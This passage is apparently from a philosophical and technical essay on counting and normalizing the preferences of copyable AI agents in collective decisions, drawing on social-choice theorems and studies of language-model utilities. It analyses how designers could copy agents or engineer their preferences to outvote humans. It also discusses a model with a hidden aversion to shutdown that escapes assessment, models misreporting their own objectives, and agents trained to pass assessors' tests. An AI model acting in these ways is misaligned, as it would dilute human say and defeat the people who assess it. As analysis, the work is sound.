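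Duplication is persuasive about pain, but it doesn't settle how many voters a group of copies should count as. Bostrom sets personal identity aside and allows that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. But in a footnote to their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom leave it open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the original. One could therefore believe that hurting a thousand copies is a thousand times as bad as hurting one, and still count them as one citizen.

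Others count running copies separately. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) does this, but adds that instances that share information might form a larger whole. In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) define a functional self by its memories, beliefs and goals and how these guide its behavior. On their account, two exact copies have the same self and the same interests, but each is a separate candidate for having welfare. Their selves diverge as the copies have different experiences. So for a thousand exact copies, someone counting subjects would find a thousand from the start, while someone counting distinct sets of interests would find one at first and more as the copies diverge.

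With current AI systems, it isn't even clear what the candidates for being counted as agents are. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a list drawn up by the philosopher David Chalmers, which includes models, the hardware instances that run them, virtual instances and threads. A virtual instance is roughly one model's part in one conversation. A thread is the series of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another. If a company uses 50 machines to handle 1,000 conversations, and each conversation switches once from a standard model to a reasoning model, there are 2 models, 50 hardware instances, 2,000 virtual instances and 1,000 threads.

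| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 2 |
| Machines | 50 |
| Threads | 1,000 |
| Virtual instances | 2,000 |

If each had a stake of 1 in some dispute, their total weight could be anything from 2 to 2,000. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether it is then one agent or eighteen. *Artificial Persons* (2026) doubts there is a clear answer for a system that can copy itself and merge with its copies at will, and notes that "one person, one vote" assumes that people are easy to count.

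The number of agents also depends on when they are counted. Shulman and Bostrom expect very rapid turnover among digital minds, because an owner can delete one and immediately replace it with a full-grown successor. A developer could start a thousand copies on the morning of a vote and delete them that evening. A census on any other day would miss them, but a count of everyone who had lived that year would include them all.

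### Counting preferences instead of agents

A town could try to avoid these questions by counting each set of preferences once, however many agents hold it. A thousand exact copies of an agent would then add no more weight than a single copy.

The developer can get around this by giving the copies trivially different preferences. Suppose the plans for the town differ in ten small details, such as the colour of the ink and the size of the paper, and each copy likes or dislikes each detail. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of preferences, enough for each of a thousand copies to have its own. If each detail matters a ten-thousandth as much as the car park, a copy's range grows from 1 to 1.001 and its stake in the car park falls to 0.999. The thousand copies then have a combined stake of 999.

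Counting each distinct set of preferences only once also ignores how many real people share it. If there are only two options, everyone who prefers one to the other has one of just two possible normalized utility functions. Each side then counts once, no matter how many people are on it, so any disagreement ends in a tie. If a coin toss breaks the tie, one voter has an even chance against a hundred.

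A more flexible repair discounts agents in proportion to how similar they are. For example, give each pair of agents a similarity between 0 and 1, and divide each agent's weight by 1 plus the sum of its similarities to all the others. A group of *n* agents with similarity *r* to one another, and none to anyone else, then has a combined weight of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is never more than 1/*r*. A thousand near-copies with a similarity of 0.999 count as barely more than one agent, and small variations no longer help them much.

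However, the discount for similarity gives sixty residents who share a religion and agree about most things, with a similarity of 0.9, a combined weight of only 1.1, less than the combined weight of 2 for two eccentrics who resemble nobody. The sixty may have reached their views separately, and they agree because the same policy would be good for each of them. Adding up preferences is supposed to reflect how many people a policy helps, and the discount removes much of that information.

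Patient designers can also adapt. Take variance normalization, with a car park in half the plans, and use the correlation between two agents' utilities as their similarity. The designer gives each agent a concern for the car park that makes up a share *c* of its variance. The rest of its variance comes from some private matter that no other agent cares about. Any two of the agents then have a similarity of *c*, and each has a stake of 2√*c* in the car park before the discount. Their combined stake is

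2*n*√*c* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

Exact copies have *c* = 1, so their combined stake is 2, the same as for a single agent. The designer does best with *c* close to 1/*n*, which gives a combined stake of about √*n*. The agents' weight therefore still grows with their number, although the discount slows the growth. For example, a thousand agents that each care mostly about something else have a combined stake of about 32.

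### One share for each creator

Copies seem suspicious because of where they came from, not because they agree. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, the original might have to share one vote with the duplicates. With *k* duplicates, the original and each duplicate would have 1/(*k* + 1) of a vote. If they all wanted the same things, the group would have the same weight as the original had alone.

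Sharing a vote in this way limits copying but not the design of preferences. Under range normalization, the developer has a stake of 0.1 in the car park. If the developer makes one agent with a stake of 1 and gives it half the vote, their side's stake rises to 0.55. It reaches 0.92 with ten such agents and approaches 1 with more. The town no longer faces the ten-thousand-resident bloc, but it still faces the equivalent of a single designed agent, which ties with ten residents.

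This arrangement disadvantages the created beings. Suppose one owner has made a thousand digital companions, and the town votes on whether to switch them all off. If the owner and the companions share one vote equally, the companions together hold slightly less than one vote. If a thousand different people had made one companion each, the companions would hold 500 votes. Each companion's say would be about 500 times as large, although the companions themselves would be no different. This is hard to reconcile with a principle that Shulman and Bostrom propose as a test of any such arrangement. The principle holds that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence.

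If the creator alone casts the vote, the created beings have no say. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI with a mind much like a human adult's, who is not allowed to vote, own property or even form political views. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents like her have a strong interest in having a say in the arrangements that govern them.

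It can also be difficult to decide who the creator is. The seventeen copies that fixed the internet connection came from an assistant that a company had built and a customer had asked for help. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal unit for such cases, the "algorithmic corporation", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. A court could then hold the corporation liable without deciding how many agents were inside it. This suits liability, where the aim is to find someone who can pay or be deterred, but it wouldn't suit a sum of preferences. Giving each corporation one share would reward whoever registered the most, and giving each owner one share would again leave the agents with none.

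### Counting by computation

Another possibility is to weight systems instead of counting agents, either by how much computation each system performs or by how much experience that computation produces. Nobody would then need to decide how many minds a server hosts.

In a thought experiment by Bostrom, a conscious mind runs on a computer made of copper wires. An engineer slides a sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and splits every switch and memory cell in the same way. There are now two computers doing the same calculation, so by Duplication there is twice as much experience. If an agent's weight were proportional to its amount of experience, its owner could double that weight by adding insulation, without changing anything the agent wants or does.

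Bostrom argues that the system might produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85, if the insulation leaks or if the parts are unreliable and merely happen to give the right results. He also describes a circuit in which every basic component has a twin but the two outputs rejoin before the next step. This creates no second stream of experience, because neither half can carry out the whole calculation independently. A measure that counted components would still double the agent's weight.

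Counting operations rewards inefficient code, since rewriting an agent to reach the same decisions in half as many steps would halve its weight. Counting experience per day rewards faster hardware. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a computation in half the time produces the same experience, so a chip twice as fast can produce twice as much experience in a day. Under either measure, owners can increase their agents' influence by buying hardware, while humans can't add capacity to their own brains in this way.

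Quantity of experience is also probably the wrong thing to measure here. It plausibly affects how bad a pain is, but if two residents want the same park equally strongly, few people would give one a larger say because her neurons are more reliable.

### Limits on copying and on votes

Shulman and Bostrom would deal with the problem partly by regulating reproduction. They argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably set quotas or make prospective parents post a bond large enough to support the child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They conclude that if such restrictions would be acceptable for humans with these abilities, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds that actually have them.

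They raise the same issue for a universal basic income. If fast-copying minds have an equal claim to it, an equal payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Mathers replies that the payments needn't be equal. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates unfairly against everyone else, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. This is a good answer about income, but it doesn't apply to voting, because needing more food or shelter isn't normally a reason to have more votes.

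In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production of such minds. They suggest that the law might give copies made by illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds of a different origin, to reduce the incentive to make them. They don't think this violates the principle about origins, because equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. But the copies would lose political power for an offence that somebody else committed. Enforcement would also be intrusive, since Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to monitor privately owned computers that could run such minds.

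Some protections don't depend on how many agents have them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for giving digital people rights against interference, such as rights to hold property, make contracts and sue, though it warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. A right not to be deleted would protect each of a thousand copies without adding weight to their side in a vote about a car park. It would still restrict what their owner could do with the hardware, and it wouldn't settle disputes where the copies and the residents both have legitimate interests.

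Shulman and Bostrom also suggest protecting humans and animals by creating a supermajority of digital minds that are well off themselves and motivated to uphold those protections. Under a rule that adds up normalized preferences, this could work for the same reason that the developer's copies do. It would also be open to the same countermove, because anyone able to create a larger population with other aims could outvote the protectors.

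## Whether real artificial agents could be given such preferences

The earlier examples assume that a designer can write down a utility function and get an agent that has it, which is realistic for a simple program. The developer's agent could be a few lines of code that check whether a plan includes a car park, score it 1 or 0, and vote for the plan with the higher score. Anyone who read the code could see the agent's preferences.

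The builder of a large language model, which learns to produce text from examples, can't directly set what the model wants. The builder chooses an objective, such as answers to imitate or a score to maximize, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its behaviour on the training examples fits that objective. The model may behave differently in other situations. Even a model that always acts as if it wanted a car park may not want one in the sense that matters for its welfare. That is a problem for the owner of the digital companion, who wants the companion itself to benefit, but not for the developer, as long as the town judges preferences by behaviour.

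### What counts as a preference

Shulman and Bostrom consider a functionalist account, on which preferences and beliefs are abstract entities that help explain how an intelligent, goal-directed process behaves. This account does not require consciousness, so they think digital minds could clearly have preferences, including trivial ones such as a wish for fourteen stars or for a red button to be pressed.

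Most of the designs in the earlier sections pass this test. If an agent lobbies, bargains and drafts plans to get a car park, the easiest explanation is that it wants one. The heating controller is a borderline case, because saying that it wants 20 degrees explains little that its wiring diagram doesn't. The machine that rates one plan at 0.5000001 probably fails, since a rounding error explains its vote better than a preference does.

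Some theories of well-being count only preferences that meet further conditions, such as being reasonable. This condition would exclude the wish of someone obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. The wish for a car park is reasonable enough, since Tom has it too. An agent that wants one particular plan out of a million, and could give no reason for wanting it, seems more like the grass counter. The agent with nothing to fear and the agent with finer senses can want the same things as a human, so their preferences are as reasonable as a human's.

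Another condition is that the agent endorses the preference, perhaps by having a second-order preference to have it. A designer can add a second-order preference without taking much weight from the original one. Suppose some plans would rewrite the agent, and it cares a tenth as much about keeping its wish for a car park as about the car park itself. Its utility range grows from 1 to 1.1, so normalization lowers its stake in the car park only from 1 to 0.91.

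Giving an agent felt desires is harder. Shulman and Bostrom mention dispositions to smile, feel stressed, experience joy or focus one's attention, and expect that digital minds could meet such requirements. A designer could produce the outward signs. But if the condition requires real joy or stress, the designer would have to know how to build an agent that feels, and an assessor would have to know how to recognize one.

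All these conditions apply to the preferences an agent has, and none requires it to care about anything else. The designs in the earlier sections get most of their weight by leaving preferences out.

### How language models choose

The most direct evidence on whether trained systems have anything like a utility function comes from language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some pairs, concentrating on those whose outcomes had close estimated utilities and had appeared in the fewest comparisons.

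They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the bell-curve function that turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large difference into near certainty. The unit of these utilities is as arbitrary as ever, so they would still need normalizing.

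The fit improved with model size. Among the largest models, which dated from 2024, fewer than 1 percent of random triples formed a cycle in which the model chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

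Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger model played six citizens per question using profiles from US census data. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 10,000 of the assembly's votes. On 2,550 other questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Those questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, so the change carried over to new pairs of outcomes, but the test didn't cover new kinds of outcome.

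The assembly had views on many subjects, and the model already shared most of them. An agent that wants only a car park is a more extreme target. Mazeika and colleagues attempted nothing like it, but their method accepts any set of target probabilities. A developer could set the target probability of choosing a plan with a car park over one without to 1, and use one half for every other pair of plans.

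The training wouldn't have to work perfectly. Suppose it leaves the agent with twenty stray preferences about unrelated yes-or-no matters, each a twentieth as strong as its wish for a car park. Under range normalization, the range of its utilities doubles, so it ties with five residents instead of ten. Under variance normalization, with car parks in half the plans, it ties with 5.6 residents instead of 5.8.

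### How far the answers depend on the question

*Utility Engineering* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same countries with two rating scales. A hierarchy of countries appeared when the scale had no neutral midpoint, but the scores were more uniform when a midpoint let the model rate lives as equal. A forced choice can therefore make indifference look like a ranking, which is a serious flaw in a test for agents whose weight depends on what they are indifferent to.

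Mazeika and colleagues found that a model with no clear preference often picks "A" (or "B") regardless of which outcome has that label, so averaging over both orders gives each outcome a choice probability of one half. But averaging wouldn't detect a model that breaks ties by a feature of the outcomes themselves, such as picking the one with the shorter description.

They also found that utilities hardly changed when they translated or rephrased the questions, added typing errors or put the questions after pages of software code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead, asking five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank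 significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

A normalization rule depends on the sizes of the differences between an agent's utilities as well as their broad order. If an agent's range stayed fixed and the utility difference between two disputed options grew by a factor of 2.47, a stake of 0.1 would become about 0.25. Trhlik and colleagues found the rankings most stable for world events, which include extremes such as nuclear war. An assessor might therefore measure a model's range fairly reliably and still be unsure of its stakes in ordinary disputes.

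Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite the objection that one can fit a utility function to almost any set of choices. They tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases by writing seven versions of an outcome, from least to most attractive, and having the models choose between each version and the same alternative. A coherent chooser should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 percent of the series passed, although the models almost always identified the better version when they compared two versions directly. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the mid-sized one, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. The test is strict, since a series fails if a better version is chosen even slightly less often than a worse one, and in most series the models tended to choose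 the more attractive versions more often. The choices seem to follow a utility function roughly, but not closely enough to reflect small differences between outcomes reliably.

### Choosing an outcome and working for it

On the functionalist account, a preference should explain more than answers to questions about preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and used them to predict held-out choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models, which didn't know about the prizes, preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, and there was no reliable effect in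 any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28.

The models may have been doing what they took the task to require, regardless of the prize. But prizes had some effect, because the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. A ranking that predicts a model's answers but not its effort is weak evidence of a desire. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when researchers asked about their preferences directly than when the models played games strategically.

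Writing the objective into the model's instructions works only partly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four models diagnose patients and told them how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision would be. They then inferred the penalties for each outcome that best explained the models' diagnoses. The inferred penalties usually moved towards the stated ones but often stopped short or overshot, and for one version of GPT-5 they moved the wrong way in a quarter of the settings. The models also described their own objectives badly. Without such instructions, the penalties that a model reported using matched between 24 and 58 percent of its decisions, while those inferred from its behaviour matched between 61 and 82 percent. An assessor who asks an agent what it wants may therefore get a sincere-sounding but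 inaccurate answer.

These experiments suggest that the developer's project is roughly feasible. Training can change which outcomes a model chooses, but nobody in these studies built a model with a single concern that determines everything it does.

### What this leaves open about welfare

Whether a language model benefits from getting what it chooses depends on which theory of well-being is correct. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper about agents built from language models, argues that these agents are more likely to have well-being if well-being consists in satisfied desires than if it consists in pleasure. If pleasure is a kind of feeling, the agents probably have none, but if it is a kind of attitude, they may have some.

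A later study with the same main title, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026), tried to measure something closer to pleasure. It showed models transcripts of two conversations, presented as their own, and asked which had made them happier. The answers were fairly coherent, and larger models' answers agreed better with their own happiness ratings. But Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that such tests can't distinguish a pleasant or unpleasant state from a preference, a value judgment or role-play. For example, a model might pick the friendlier conversation because it judges that a person would have enjoyed it more. Ren and colleagues also trained inputs that raise their measure of well-being, so a designer could target that measure as well as preferences.

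In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts to forecast the welfare of digital minds, which they defined as computer systems with subjective experience. They surveyed 67 participants in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Participants then estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare would come from super-beneficiaries ten years after that creation, here meaning digital minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare.

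The most common answer was 0 percent, the median was 7.5 percent and the mean was 23.1 percent. Sceptics doubted that anyone could build such minds so soon or would profit from doing so, and some questioned whether "1,000 times" means anything when comparing different kinds of mind. Some suggested that more processing might let a mind distinguish similar states more finely without a matching gain in welfare, which would weaken the case for the agent with finer senses. Others thought that even a few super-beneficiaries could account for most of the total. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

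The question was about capacity for welfare, but an agent can gain weight under a normalization rule without having an unusual capacity for welfare. The participants also doubted that a system without experience could have welfare, giving this a median probability of 10 percent. If they are right, an agent without experience could pass the functionalist test and still not benefit from having its preferences satisfied.

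### Checking a claim of indifference

Applying a normalization rule requires knowing an agent's preferences over the whole option set, but an assessor sees only a sample of the agent's choices. Consistently making the same choice can show that an agent has a preference, but the assessor would have to test everything the agent might care about to show that it has no others.

Suppose half the plans include a car park, and a model's choices suggest that it has the car park agent's utilities of 1 and 0. But one plan in 10,000 would shut the model down, and the model gives those plans a utility of −99. An assessor who tests 1,000 random pairs of plans has an 82 percent chance of seeing no shutdown plan. The assessor would need about 15,000 pairs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

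| Rule | Stake in the car park if the assessor misses the shutdowns | Actual stake |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 2 | 0.90 |

This can happen without anyone lying. Under range normalization, a missed option can only make the measured range too small, so gaps in the sample can only favour the agent. The same is true of humans, but an assessor can assume that a human fears death and pain without testing for it. Mazeika and colleagues' method of choosing pairs would help little, because it concentrates on outcomes with similar estimated utilities, and for a nearly indifferent agent that describes almost all outcomes.

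A better method is to guess what else the agent might care about and offer it a gamble that tests that concern against the car park. An agent that cares only about the car park should agree to be shut down if that raises the chance of a car park at all, even from 50 to 50.1 percent. If it refuses, it has another preference. The test works only for concerns the assessor thinks of, and only if the agent would make the same choice when the offer was real. A designer who knows which gambles the assessor will offer can also train the agent to give the expected answers.

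Looking inside the model may eventually help. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple detectors to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and in larger models these did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. But they trained the detectors on those choices, so the detectors offer little assurance about the model's utilities for kinds of outcome the choices didn't cover.

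The short program that scores plans by their car parks has none of these problems, because an inspector can read its whole utility function, but few people would think it has any welfare. If the town gave weight only to agents whose preferences it could check completely, it would count that program but not the language models.

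## Whether any rule can resist designed preferences

Each rule examined so far rewards some design, whether two-level preferences, a rare concern or finer senses. Armstrong remarks in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that only a dictatorship can both respect unanimity and be immune to lying. This covers other rules too, both individual normalizations, which set an agent's scale from its own preferences alone, and collective ones, in which the scale may also depend on what the others want. The post gives no proof, but the claim follows from a series of theorems about voting, which apply to designed preferences as well as to lies.

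### From lying to designing

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the first of these theorems in the 1970s. *Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2011) sets out its assumptions: there are finitely many options, at least three; voters may rank them in any way; and every voter always has a dominant strategy, meaning a vote that is best for that voter whatever the others do. The only rules that meet these conditions let one voter decide everything.

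That theorem covers rules that pick a winner without using chance. Gibbard extended it to lotteries in 1977, but only for rules that use rankings alone, and normalization rules also use the sizes of the differences between utilities. Aanund Hylland extended it to rules that use this information in 1980, in a paper that remained unpublished. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. It assumes at least three options, members who maximize expected utility, and a single favourite option for each member. A rule is strategy-proof if no member can raise its expected utility by submitting a utility function other than its own. If a strategy-proof rule also chooses an option whenever it is everyone's favourite, the rule must be a random dictatorship, which gives each member a fixed chance of being picked and then adopts that member's favourite.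 *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) reaches the same result for rules that use a lottery to choose a set of options.

The proof for two members shows why compromise disappears. Suppose Mira's favourite is the park, and Tom's is the car park, with the park a very close second. Tom could get the park for certain by submitting it as his favourite. The rule must therefore give him almost his highest possible utility, so nearly all the probability goes to the park and the car park. The split between them can't depend on the rest of Mira's preferences, because if it did, she would submit whichever version made the park more likely. Further steps show that the split is the same for every pair of favourites, with probability *λ* for Mira's and 1 − *λ* for Tom's.

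Now suppose that both rate the library just below their own favourites. The park and the library together can't get a probability of more than *λ*. Otherwise, if Mira really liked the library best and the park almost as much, she would gain by rating the park just above the library instead. By the same reasoning, the car park and the library together can't get more than 1 − *λ*. These two totals add up to at most 1, but they count the library twice. Since the three probabilities add up to exactly 1, the library's probability must be zero.

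Armstrong's claim follows because a rule that adds up normalized utilities chooses the option with the highest total rather than a random member's favourite. Unless one member always gets its way, some member can sometimes gain by lying about its preferences.

The theorem also applies when the submitted preferences are real. If a designer with utility function *u* builds an agent with utility function *v*, the rule receives *v*, just as it would from a member who has *u* and reports *v*. So whenever the designer would benefit from lying in this way, they would also benefit from building the agent, and an inspection would confirm that the agent's reported preferences are its own.

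### How much room the theorem leaves

The theorem shows that designing an agent's preferences is advantageous in at least one situation, but not that it often is. This is consistent with variance normalization, which gives a designer no reason to distort preferences when they have no idea which dispute will arise. *Lying in negotiations* describes the opposite case, in which one party is honest and the other knows the honest party's preferences. The liar can get any outcome that the rule would produce for some possible partner by claiming to have that partner's preferences.

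A designer who knows what the residents want can give the agent whichever preferences best serve the designer's aims, so the residents are protected only by the limit on how much the rule lets any possible agent change the outcome. Under range normalization, an agent that wants only one plan adds 1 to that plan's total, so the designer can secure any plan that trails the leader by less than 1. Under variance normalization with 100 plans, the designer can make up a gap of about 10.05. Under random dictatorship, the designer controls the outcome only when the rule picks the agent.

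*Lying in negotiations* suggests several defences, including inspecting a partner's code. Code inspection doesn't work against designed preferences, but hiding one's own preferences still helps, because the designer then has to guess which agent to build. Dealing with many parties at once also helps, because a designer can rarely exploit all of them with one set of preferences.

Dutta and colleagues relax the theorem's assumptions by requiring each member's utilities for any two options to be either equal or at least some fixed amount apart. They then construct a strategy-proof rule for such members that isn't a random dictatorship. As the fixed amount shrinks towards zero, however, any sequence of such rules approaches random dictatorship wherever it converges. The exception therefore offers little protection against a designer who can make the differences between an agent's utilities as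 small as necessary.

Another way to resist designed preferences is to give up unanimity. A rule could draw two plans at random and hold a majority vote between them. Members then have no reason to misrepresent their preferences, and the developer's agent counts as one voter. But if there are 100 plans and everyone has the same favourite, that plan has only a 2 percent chance of being drawn.

Börgers and Smith drop the requirement that each voter have a vote that is best whatever the others do. For two voters, they find rules that improve on random dictatorship whatever the voters believe about each other, if each voter's expected utility is calculated from that voter's own beliefs. If the rules are judged by the voters' actual preferences instead, none does at least as well as random dictatorship in every case and better in some, even when the standard is the sum of the voters' range-normalized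 utilities. Votes under such a rule also depend on beliefs, so a designer could choose the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences.

### The price of random dictatorship

Random dictatorship resists designed preferences. With ten residents and the developer's agent, each of the eleven has a one in eleven chance of deciding, and changing the agent's preferences cannot raise its chance. Under range normalization, the same agent could count as much as all ten residents combined in an ordinary dispute.

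Dutta and colleagues illustrate the drawback of random dictatorship with an example of 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, but they all share the same second choice, which random dictatorship never selects. Suppose each voter assigns a utility of 1 to their own favourite, 0.99 to the shared second choice and 0 to the other voters' favourites. Random dictatorship then gives each voter an expected utility of 0.001, while selecting the second choice would give everyone 0.99 for certain.

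Random dictatorship also ignores how much a decision matters to the people who lose. Under range normalization, three residents could stop a single agent designed to favour torturing them, but under random dictatorship even a thousand couldn't rule out the torture, because the agent would still have one chance in 1,001 of deciding. If the town made one such decision every day, the agent would have about a 63 percent chance of deciding at least once within 1,000 days. This rule, too, is vulnerable to copying, since a thousand copies of the agent among ten residents would decide 99 percent of the time.

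Designed preferences cause a further difficulty because they often contain ties. The agent that wants a car park likes half the plans equally, so it has no single favourite for the rule to adopt. The usual fix is to put the members in a random order. The first member narrows the list to its favourites, the second narrows what remains, and so on. This rule is still strategy-proof, but it can be inefficient. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) gives an example with four members and four options, in which the rule chooses *a* and *b* with probability 5/12 each and *c* and *d* with probability 1/12 each. All four members would be better off with an even chance of *a* or *b*, for any utilities consistent with their rankings.

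They prove that no other repair avoids the problem. With at least four members and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to preferences with ties can treat all members alike and all options alike while also avoiding such waste and being strategy-proof, even under a weaker definition of strategy-proofness than Gibbard's.

### When everyone designs

If residents can build agents to represent them, one-sided manipulation becomes a contest. Sobel (1998), *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, studies such contests over the division of goods. Each participant chooses a utility function to submit, and relative utilitarianism then divides the goods. The submitted functions must be increasing, so that more is always better, and concave, so that each further unit adds no more than the one before.

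The benchmark is a market in which everyone has the same budget. Each person buys the bundle they like best among those that they can afford and that don't exceed the total supply, and prices adjust until purchases match supply. Sobel proves that any such allocation, computed from the participants' true utilities, is an equilibrium outcome of the contest, where equilibrium means that nobody can gain by changing only their own submission. Under some further conditions, these are the only equilibrium outcomes in which nobody randomizes. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had already shown for two participants that equal-budget allocations are equilibria under a class of bargaining rules.

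Equality comes back because a participant can submit preferences that defend an equal share. The case of a single good shows how. Suppose *n* agents share the computing power of one server, and an agent that receives a share *x* has a utility of

min(*x*/*s*, 1).

Its utility rises steadily until it is sated at a share *s*. (Sobel requires utility functions to keep increasing, but a negligible upward slope beyond *s* would satisfy this.) The calculations below follow from the definition of relative utilitarianism and are not Sobel's.

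An agent sated at *s* = 1/*n* always gets at least 1/*n*, whatever increasing concave functions the others have. If it received less, some other agent would have a share *y* larger than 1/*n*. Because that agent's utility is concave and runs from 0 to 1, the last unit it received added utility at a rate of at most 1/*y*, which is less than *n*. The sated agent gains utility at a rate of *n* until it reaches 1/*n*, so moving a little computing power to it would raise total utility. If everyone submits this function, everyone gets 1/*n*, the same share that equal budgets would buy.

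### One designed agent among honest humans

The outcome is very different when only one side designs its agent's preferences. Suppose a digital companion and a human share a server, and the companion's owner wants it to have as much computing power as possible. If the companion's share is *x*, the human's utility is her own share, 1 − *x*. If the owner designs the companion to be fully satisfied with 99 percent of the server, each unit it receives up to that point adds 1/0.99 to total utility and subtracts only 1 from the human's. Maximizing the total therefore gives the companion 99 percent of the server. The owner gives up almost nothing, since the companion still wants nearly all the computing power.

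Humans usually value the first units of a good more than later ones. If the human's utility is the square root of her share, the companion can reach its satiation point only if

1/*s* ≥ 1/(2√(1 − *s*)),

which holds up to *s* = 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. No other concave function would get it more. A companion sated at a higher level would receive less, because its utility would rise too slowly to win the last units. With a utility equal to its share, it would get 75 percent.

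Adding more humans doesn't help if their utilities are proportional to their shares. Their total utility is then the same however they divide what the companion leaves, so a thousand humans together lose 99 percent of the server, just as one does. Humans with square-root utilities are better protected.

| Humans | Companion's share, proportional utilities | Companion's share, square-root utilities | Equal share |
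|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 46% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 99% | 18% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

The second column uses a companion sated at 0.99, and the third uses the best design for each number of humans. With 1,000 humans, the companion gets about 65 times as much as each human.

Humans can't easily make themselves indifferent to everything above an equal share, but they could send delegates designed to be indifferent. This would restore equality between individual agents, so the companion's owner would make copies of it instead. One human's delegate competing with nine copies of the companion is guaranteed only a tenth of the server.

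The defence also depends on the companion's utility being concave. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) notes that we can interpret this assumption as knowledge that the agents are risk-averse. But a designer has no reason to give the companion concave utility. Suppose the companion's utility is 1 if it gets at least 99 percent of the server and 0 otherwise, and it faces a human's delegate that is sated at one half. Giving the companion 99 percent yields a total of 1.02, because the delegate gets 0.02 from the rest. Giving the delegate everything yields only 1, so the companion gets the 99 percent. In a larger group whose other members are all sated at 1/*n*, an agent that gets no utility below some threshold can obtain just under 2/*n*, or twice an equal share. A program that needs most of a server's memory to run at all may have preferences like these for ordinary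 technical reasons.

### Measuring from a default

Another family of rules measures each agent's utilities from a reference point, such as the default outcome if the group does nothing. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong expresses many of these rules in terms of how much utility an agent would give up, outside the decision at hand, to control that decision. Range normalization uses the amount the agent would give up to take control from a nemesis, while Armstrong's mutual worth bargaining solution uses the amount it would give up to replace the default with its own choice. The Nash bargaining solution and variance normalization don't fit this form.

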